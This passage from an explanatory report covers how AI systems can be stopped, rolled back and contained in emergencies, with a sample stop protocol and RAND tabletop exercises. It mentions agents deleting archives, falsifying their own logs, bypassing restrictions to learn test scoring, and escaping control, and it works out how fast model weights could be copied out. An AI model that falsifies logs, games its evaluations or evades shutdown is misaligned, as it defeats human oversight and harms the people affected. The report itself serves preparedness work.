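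Engineers had designed the data centres to switch to backup power when the grid was disturbed. After the 2024 event, owners told NERC, the grid's reliability watchdog, that their sites had done so, according to its *Incident Review*. The American Public Power Association adds that the utility's equipment disconnected none of the roughly 1,500 megawatts involved.

If a utility cuts off a data centre, it may therefore only cause the site's generators to start. Many sites keep enough fuel for a day or longer, and a day is 72 times the 20-minute window in the archive case. To stop the computers sooner, somebody also has to turn off the generators, which are inside the building. An operator willing to do that could have switched off the computers directly.

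Cutting power to several large sites at once could also cause trouble elsewhere on the grid. When some data centres left the grid in July 2026, the voltage rose, and a second group with a demand of 1,099 megawatts then disconnected too. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes the standards allow. So a well-run grid can sometimes absorb a large, sudden loss of demand. But Behr (2026), in *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, reports that the watchdog has warned of cascading outages if the largest data centres stay unregulated. Officials who want to disconnect many sites would be wise to warn the grid operator first.

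### Why officials could not act quickly within the law

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the obstacle that Colgan and colleagues found as mainly legal. US electricity rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in this kind of emergency. Their drafters did not imagine that activity inside a data center could endanger people thousands of miles away.

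Congress wrote the best-known emergency clause, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, to keep power on rather than to shut things down. It lets the Energy Department order power plants to run and utilities to connect and deliver electricity during a shortage. In July 2026 the department told East Coast data centres to come off the grid during a heatwave so that homes could have more power for air conditioning. But the data centres were to switch to their own generators, so the computers could keep running (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

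If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic route. Heatmap notes that getting one and carrying it out could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would probably not help in the study's example, because the medium-sized firm would be too small for the bill to cover and the developer would have no control over the agent even if ordered to stop it.

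The study is persuasive about what officials can compel, but officials may not need to compel anybody. Most data centre operators would surely want to stop an agent running in their building if it was attacking hospitals. A phone call from an official they recognised, with evidence they could check, would be much faster than going to court.

### When somebody has copied the weights

All of these measures assume that people know where the model is running, which they may not if someone has copied its weights. If the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, an intruder with a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy them in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. In the archive case, an engineer with clear authority stopped the agent at minute 15. If the agent had been copying weights at that rate instead of deleting records, it would have finished before she stopped it.

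A copy of a model does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable chips, which may give investigators time to find it. If there are only a few copies, investigators can ask the companies hosting them to shut them down. Once weights are published, nobody has a list of the copies, and the developer cannot stop them. But the owners of tools that a copy might use can still block it. For example, a bank can refuse an agent's payment instructions without knowing whose computer the agent is running on.

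Michael Vermeer of RAND has explored a more extreme response: "hunter/killer" agents that would track down a rogue system and disrupt it. Hall calls this far more speculative than ordinary containment. It would also require releasing another powerful agent in a hurry and having a reliable way to stop that agent too. Vermeer thinks local measures would have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

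### How a rollback works

Returning to an earlier version of a model takes four steps:

1. Keep the earlier version. The provider needs its weights, its written instructions, its filters and its tool settings, because a change to any of these can alter its behaviour. Somebody also has to check that it still works with the rest of the system. At Knight Capital, staff went back to software that no longer did, and the losses grew.
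2. Redirect the traffic. The provider loads the earlier version onto its servers and sends new requests there, usually a small share at first. It also has to stop or finish the tasks that the faulty version has already begun.
3. Revoke the faulty version's credentials and give the earlier version new ones. Otherwise a forgotten task could keep acting after customers have moved. If the agent is doing harm, this step should come first.
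4. Check the result. Staff confirm which version is answering, look for tasks still running on the faulty one, and repeat the test that exposed the fault. This is easy to get wrong, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, when staff at first overlooked one version of the model.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and later withdrew it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it had released the update because other tests and a trial with users looked good.

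By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. A day was acceptable for a chatbot that flattered people but would be far too long for an agent deleting an archive. The change to the instructions is the more useful example for emergencies because it limited the harm while the slower rollback went ahead.

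Anthropic had a similar experience a few months later, described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On 25 August 2025 it changed the settings on some of its servers, and Claude began to insert stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September. A separate change made the same day as the first also worsened some answers. Engineers reversed it for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after users' reports suggested the second had the same fault. Most of the delay came from recognising the faults, which appeared only on some servers and for some requests, and which the company's usual tests had missed.

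### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes only what the system will do next. People have to repair the effects of its earlier actions one by one, and they can't repair some of them.

| What the system did | What people can still do | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Sent messages | Send corrections | What recipients learned, or did before the correction arrived |
| Copied data to outsiders | Change exposed passwords and warn the people affected | The outsiders' knowledge of the data |
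| Made payments | Ask the bank to recall or freeze the money | Payments that the recipient has already moved on |
| Deleted files | Restore a separate copy | The loss of anything that had no copy |
| Created new accounts | Find the accounts and close them | Whatever somebody did through them in the meantime |
| Gave answers to other agents | Trace and repeat the work that used those answers | Decisions that people have already acted on |

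All of these repairs depend on a record of what the system did, and a rollback that wipes the servers can destroy that record. In the Brown study's example, the agent falsified its own logs, so investigators would need records from its victims, such as the banks that handled the payments.

Some repairs are more urgent than others. A bank may be able to freeze a transfer within the first hour but not the next day, whereas a company can still restore files from a good backup a week later. If an agent has both deleted files and sent money, staff should ring the bank first.

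### Harm to the people who depend on the system

Stopping a system can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the emergency. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organisations to have a plan. A design studio that loses its AI model for a day will miss deadlines. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions might overlook a dangerous dose, because its pharmacists may no longer have the time or practice to check every prescription themselves.

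O'Brien and colleagues suggested falling back on an older model or human staff, which advocates compare to hospitals' backup power. The provider would stop the dangerous model and send its customers' requests to a weaker, better-understood one. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, similarly told Hall that a kill switch should be a set of measures that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system.

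Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 daily prescriptions contain a dangerous mistake. The current model catches 18 of them, an older model would catch 14, and busy staff without a model would catch 8. Switching to the older model would let through four more mistakes a day, while turning the model off and leaving the checks to staff would let through ten more.

A fallback also makes it reasonable to stop sooner. Under the earlier formula, if a false stop costs $10 million and a late one $90 million, the provider should stop when the chance of danger exceeds 10 percent. If a fallback cuts the cost of a false stop to $1 million, the threshold falls to about 1.1 percent. A regulator who wants early stops might therefore achieve more by requiring fallbacks than by raising the fines for late stops.

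Switching to an older model helps only if that model doesn't have the same fault, and it may if the same company trained both models by the same methods. A weaker model may also be easier to fool, so an attacker could set off a false alarm to force a switch to it. A provider that has filled its servers with the new model also can't move every customer to the old one within minutes unless it has kept some capacity free or can quickly reload the machines.

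A fallback can fail along with the main model if one order can stop both. Lawfare describes the European Union's concern that a provider subject to US law must obey US orders, regardless of its contracts. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Some agencies would have to replace foreign services with European ones, which is a slow and expensive way to get a fallback. A hospital could get one more cheaply for its most urgent tasks by keeping a small open-weight model on its own computers.

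Even a more capable model can be a poor substitute for the one it replaces. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users who were attached to the older model complained, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. A company that relies on details of a model's behavior, such as the exact layout of its answers, could also find a replacement unsuitable, for more practical reasons. It can check beforehand by running on the fallback model for a day.

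### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Cancelling a mistaken order also takes preparation. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency held a missile drill during a change of shift. The drill's recorded message wrongly included the words "this is not a drill", and one officer, who later said he had believed it, sent a real warning to phones across the state. He confirmed the warning when the software prompted him, and nobody else had to approve it.

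| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | Phones showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile |
| 8:10 a.m. | The agency's head learned from the US military that there was no missile |
| 8:12 a.m. | Staff cancelled the alert, which stopped it from going to more phones |
| 8:20 a.m. | The agency posted a correction on social media |
| 8:45 a.m. | Phones showed a message that the alert was false |

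The cancellation at 8:12 did not notify people who had already received the warning. They needed a second message, and a 2018 investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, found that the agency that issued the warning had never prepared one. Staff could send a ready-made missile warning in a few clicks, but for the correction they had to work out which kind of alert to use, consult a federal agency and write the text. So people who were hiding in bathtubs and saying goodbye to their families waited 38 minutes for the correction, 35 of them after the agency's head knew that the warning was false.

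A company that stops an AI system by mistake could get into the same position. Within minutes, customers may have switched to paper, other firms may have blocked the system's credentials, and a data centre may have disconnected it. The engineer who gave the order can't reverse all this with one command. The customers, the other firms and the data centre each have to be told, through a channel they trust, that the order was a mistake, and then undo their own part. They should also demand proof, because an intruder who wanted a dangerous system running again could forge such a message.

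Restarting a system that somebody stopped for good reason can wait until several people agree. But if an engineer stopped the wrong system because she mistyped a name, delay does harm without making anyone safer. She should be able to withdraw the order as quickly as she gave it, as long as the record shows that the named system was never under suspicion. After its false missile alert in 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency began to require two people to send a warning, and added a command that could send a correction within seconds.

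## What to write down before the emergency

Hawaii's emergency agency prepared a correction message only after it had needed one. Most AI developers seem no better prepared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds and leave unclear who has the authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy, since revised, half marks for its emergency procedures, mainly because the company promised to develop them but described few steps.

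The law offers equally little guidance. The legal scholar Oren Perez surveyed 40 laws and guidelines on AI from the United States, Europe and Asia for *The Law of Stop*. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to restart.

### What the preparedness studies recommend

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025) found no agreed point at which losing control of an AI system should set off an emergency response. They ask developers to write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They ask governments to consider compulsory incident reporting and to protect employees who raise the alarm.

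*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) fits similar measures into the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, already uses this cycle in its guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The paper is mostly about prevention, which it compares to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. It suggests suspending access to a dangerous model during the response phase, and holding no-blame investigations and regular rehearsals of past incidents during recovery.

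Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends that governments draft agreements before a crisis so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch during one. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of refrigerant gases and existed as a full draft years before governments were ready to adopt it.

None of this work tested a protocol. Zhang and colleagues compared laws and company policies, and Chatham House drew on interviews and earlier crises such as COVID-19 and the WannaCry cyberattack. Those crises lasted days or years, so they are weak evidence about what to do when there are only 20 minutes to act.

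In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how ready governments are. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a deployed model, and rated 13 of them against a set of invented crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. These were also among the scenarios in which governments could improvise least. But the researchers rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and they call the numbers illustrative.

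*The Law of Stop* examines 1,213 incidents of AI harm and finds that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means for AI agents and legal authority for economic and social harms. Two language models classified the incidents, and reported incidents aren't a random sample, so the percentages are rough. Still, a protocol for agents that only names a decision-maker would probably leave out what is most often missing, the technical means to stop them.

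### Where the studies disagree about who decides

Somani and colleagues leave escalation to developers. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require safety policies, but in an emergency the developer would restrict its own model and cloud providers could cut off the hardware. Chatham House wants governments to hold emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Judges would set limits on those powers, and national AI safety institutes would serve as the technical authorities.

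Who may act should depend on the kind of emergency, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026). In an accident, such as several agents setting one another off faster than people can follow, automatic circuit breakers should act without authorisation. If an AI system is deliberately working against human control, people should escalate step by step, with more senior approval for each step. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre, the next class restricts networks and other infrastructure, and the most severe shuts down power and other essentials on a large scale. Gruetzemacher expects such a shutdown to be catastrophic in itself and would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control over the future.

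Under this scheme, responders have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they know who decides, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would be hard to classify even now, because they bypassed restrictions on purpose, but apparently to learn how their test was scored.

Sorting by how much damage the response would do is easier, because a company can estimate that in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests this too, saying that a measure is justified only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. Under the stopping threshold given earlier, the threatened damage must be even larger if the alarm is probably false.

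The studies conflict less if each decision-maker acts on a different timescale. Company staff can take narrow, reversible steps within minutes. A government can take over within hours or days if the company refuses to act or can no longer contain the harm.

### Ten things to settle

A protocol has to settle ten items. The people writing it can answer most questions about who acts and when, because the answers vary little between emergencies, but they can't know in advance what will be happening.

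| Item | Fixed beforehand or judged at the time? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly fixed | Software can count deletions, but nobody can list every danger |
| Decider and deputies | Fixed | Looking for the right person uses up the time for deciding |
| Permitted actions, from narrow to broad | List fixed, choice judged | The company knows what each action costs, but not what harm it will have to end |
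| Deadline | Fixed | People under pressure expect the next minute to settle the question |
| Default action | Fixed | It applies when nobody is there to judge |
| People to notify | Names fixed, message judged | Phone numbers don't depend on the emergency, but the facts do |
| Expiry | Fixed | Whoever holds the power may want to keep it |
| Restart | Approvers and required evidence fixed, decision judged | Only the incident reveals what needs repair |
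| Later review | Date and reviewers fixed, findings judged | People put off embarrassing reviews |
| Protection for good faith | Promise fixed, application judged | Staff must trust it before they act, but reviewers can assess an action only afterwards |

The trigger for an emergency stop has to come while people can still carry out the stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by severity, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work, so the trigger has to come before that level.

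Naming one person to decide matters even when everyone has permission to act. *The Law of Stop* describes how Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. Riders walked past him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use. He died ten days later. An alert sent to a whole team can go unanswered in the same way.

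In a company, only the emergency authority should expire. The stop should stay in force until the people responsible for restarts make a decision.

### A sample protocol

The following example protocol, with invented times, is for a developer that tests AI agents on its own computers and sells access to the same model. Minutes count from the first alert.

1. Trigger: An agent uses a system outside its written permissions, exceeds its cap on deletions or spending, or interferes with its monitoring. Any employee may also raise an alert about a danger that is not on this list.
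2. Decider and deputies: The duty engineer decides. If nobody acknowledges the alert by minute 2, the software pages the deputy. If there is still no answer at minute 4, it pages the incident commander.
3. Permitted actions: (A) Pause one agent and keep its memory. (B) Stop the whole job and withdraw its credentials. (C) Stop every research agent that uses the same model. (D) Shut down the model for customers and switch them to the fallback. The duty engineer or deputy may order A or B alone, and the commander may order A, B or C alone. D needs both the commander and the duty executive, but the commander may order it alone if the executive hasn't answered within 10 minutes. Staff save the logs first if this doesn't delay the stop.
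4. Deadline: By minute 5, whoever has the alert orders an action or records the evidence that the alert is false.
5. Default action: If neither has happened by minute 5, the software takes action A. If the agent is still running a minute later, the software takes action B. It never takes C or D.
6. People to notify: The software immediately tells the job's owner and the security team. If an agent has entered another organisation's systems, the commander phones that organisation within an hour of finding out. The legal team files any reports the law requires.
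7. Expiry: Emergency authority ends four hours after the first action. The stop stays in force, and the restart panel takes over.
8. Restart: After a real incident, the panel's three members, from safety, security and a team with no stake in the job, must all agree. They need a written explanation of the cause, a tested repair and every alert about the same system from the past 90 days. The system then runs for 24 hours with restricted tools and network access. After a false alarm, the duty engineer and one person from outside the job's team may restart it at once.
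9. Later review: Within seven days, two people who took no part examine the stop. Every month they also examine ten alerts after which staff let the system continue.
10. Protection: Nobody loses pay, promotion or a job because of a stop that was reasonable given what they knew. A central budget pays for false stops.

The restricted first day in item 8 comes from Gruetzemacher, who recommends that systems return in a "safe mode" until staff have verified that the threat is gone. The 90 days of alerts are included because OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July when its incident leaders did not know what another team had seen in May.

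Item 4 is stricter than OpenAI's 30-minute rule because a pause does little harm here. A company whose agents control machinery would need a different action A, because a sudden pause might hurt someone.

### The protocol in two alerts

Suppose the software alerts twice in one week that a research agent has connected to an outside computer that isn't in its written permissions. The first alert, at 2 a.m., is real, but the second, at 2 p.m., is a false alarm because a colleague approved the connection that morning and forgot to update the permissions.

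| Minute | Real alert | False alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software pages the duty engineer | The software pages the duty engineer |
| 1 | Nobody answers | She acknowledges the alert and opens the logs |
| 2 | The software pages the deputy | She can't tell whether anyone approved the connection |
| 3 | The deputy acknowledges the alert and opens the logs | She pauses the agent |
| 4 | The deputy is still reading | She confirms that the agent has stopped |
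| 5 | The software pauses the agent by default | The job's owner sends her the morning's approval |
| 7 | The deputy notices a second agent on the same outside computer | A colleague from another team checks the approval |
| 8 | The deputy stops the whole job and withdraws its credentials | The colleague is still checking |
| 10 | The deputy confirms that nothing in the job is running and pages the commander | The colleague confirms that the approval predates the alert and covers the connection |
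| 11 | The commander is connecting | They restart the agent |
| 15 | The commander finds that an agent logged in to another company's server | |
| 18 | The commander stops every research agent that uses the model | |
| 40 | The commander phones the other company | |
| 245 | Emergency authority ends and the restart panel takes over | |

At minute 3, the two engineers knew equally little. The protocol worked in both cases because neither had to identify the danger before the pause, and the false stop lasted only eight minutes.

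The default paused the first agent while the deputy was still reading, but a person had to notice the second. The same default would have saved the archive even if everyone at the company had been asleep. If the alert had come six minutes after the deletions began, the software would have paused the agent at minute 11, nine minutes before the last copies were gone. The default would have been too slow for Knight Capital, which needed a cap that blocked the orders themselves.

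Item 4 is the weak point, because a tired deputy could have marked the real alert as false at minute 4, and nothing would have stopped the agents. The monthly sample of ten alerts might eventually reveal a habit of wrongly marking alerts as false, but not in time to stop the agents that night.

### What RAND's exercises found

The cheapest way to test a protocol is a tabletop exercise, in which the people named in it talk through an invented emergency. *AI Security Priorities* recommends these exercises partly to clarify who has the authority to decide.

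RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each run took two hours and had 11 to 14 people, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. The participants played the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

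In the first half they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading worldwide.

The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had attacked, but wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks if AI agents had escaped. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better defending critical infrastructure.

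In all four runs, participants doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest ones, but they didn't know which those were and would have needed help from the companies that made and ran the systems. They concluded that somebody should have written a plan before the crisis.

These are opinions that experienced people gave under mild pressure, and the researchers drew them from written notes. They also chose a scenario in which control was already lost. The exercise is therefore good evidence that officials would lack a plan, but it can't show whether a plan would work.

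RAND has used the same format widely. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios. Other organisers have published less. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour session that the US cybersecurity agency held with companies, mainly about sharing information and working together.

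AI developers rehearse too, but they don't seem to have published any results. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives are preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, largely by educating members of Congress. That preparation doesn't test whether anyone can stop a model. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

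The choice of scenarios can also skew what people prepare for. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this happened to US officials, because 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism. They recommend picking a few yes-or-no features and covering every combination. A developer could vary whether the alert is real, whether it comes at night and whether more than one agent is involved, which gives eight scenarios.

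### Drills and measured stop times

In a drill, the company runs a harmless job, makes it set off the trigger, has staff stop it, and times each stage until somebody confirms that the job has ended. If the drill is unannounced, the times include delays such as finding a phone in the dark and remembering a password. The company should plan around the slowest times, as the nuclear guide does.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If a stop fails with probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A stop that fails one time in ten would still pass ten drills in a row 35 percent of the time. Bringing that chance below 5 percent takes 29 straight successes, or about seven months of weekly drills. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with the same confidence takes 299 straight successes, or almost six years of weekly drills.

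The company can test the automatic part much more often, because testing on a dummy job doesn't require waking anyone. Daily tests would reach 299 in ten months. They might have exposed a fault like the one in OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September, but only if the dummy job was similar enough to the real one. People need fewer but more varied drills, including some false alerts so that they also practise restarting quickly.

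Unannounced drills carry risks, as Hawaii's missile alert showed. Somebody who isn't taking part should watch for real alerts and be able to call off the drill. Messages to outsiders should go only to test addresses. Afterwards, the company should tell staff how long each stage took but not rank individuals, because ranking may teach engineers to press the button quickly and skip the confirmation.

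### What others can do within hours

Legal reporting deadlines are too slow to help other organisations protect themselves. Zhang and colleagues list these deadlines. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will require one within 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The sample protocol requires a phone call within one hour so that the other company can block an agent that may still be inside its systems.

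In that time, a cloud provider can also end the agent's jobs, and rival developers can check whether their own agents are behaving the same way. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share safety information. For emergencies they would also need phone numbers that somebody answers at night, and prior agreement on what the caller may disclose.

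Governments can do less, because they rarely agree on anything new within hours. Chatham House accepts that talks among many countries are too slow for an emergency and suggests direct lines between decision-makers and joint teams of technical experts from allied countries. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, participants wanted a channel to China that already existed when the crisis began. A government could use such a channel to tell another within the hour that an attack came from escaped agents and not from its own armed forces, and to ask it to check a particular data centre. Gruetzemacher lists a simultaneous shutdown in several countries among the possible measures, but those countries would have to agree on the conditions and the legal powers long beforehand.

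All of these calls depend on a working network. Participants in one RAND run pointed out that the escaped agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. A developer can prepare by keeping the contact list on paper and testing a second way to reach the most important people on it.
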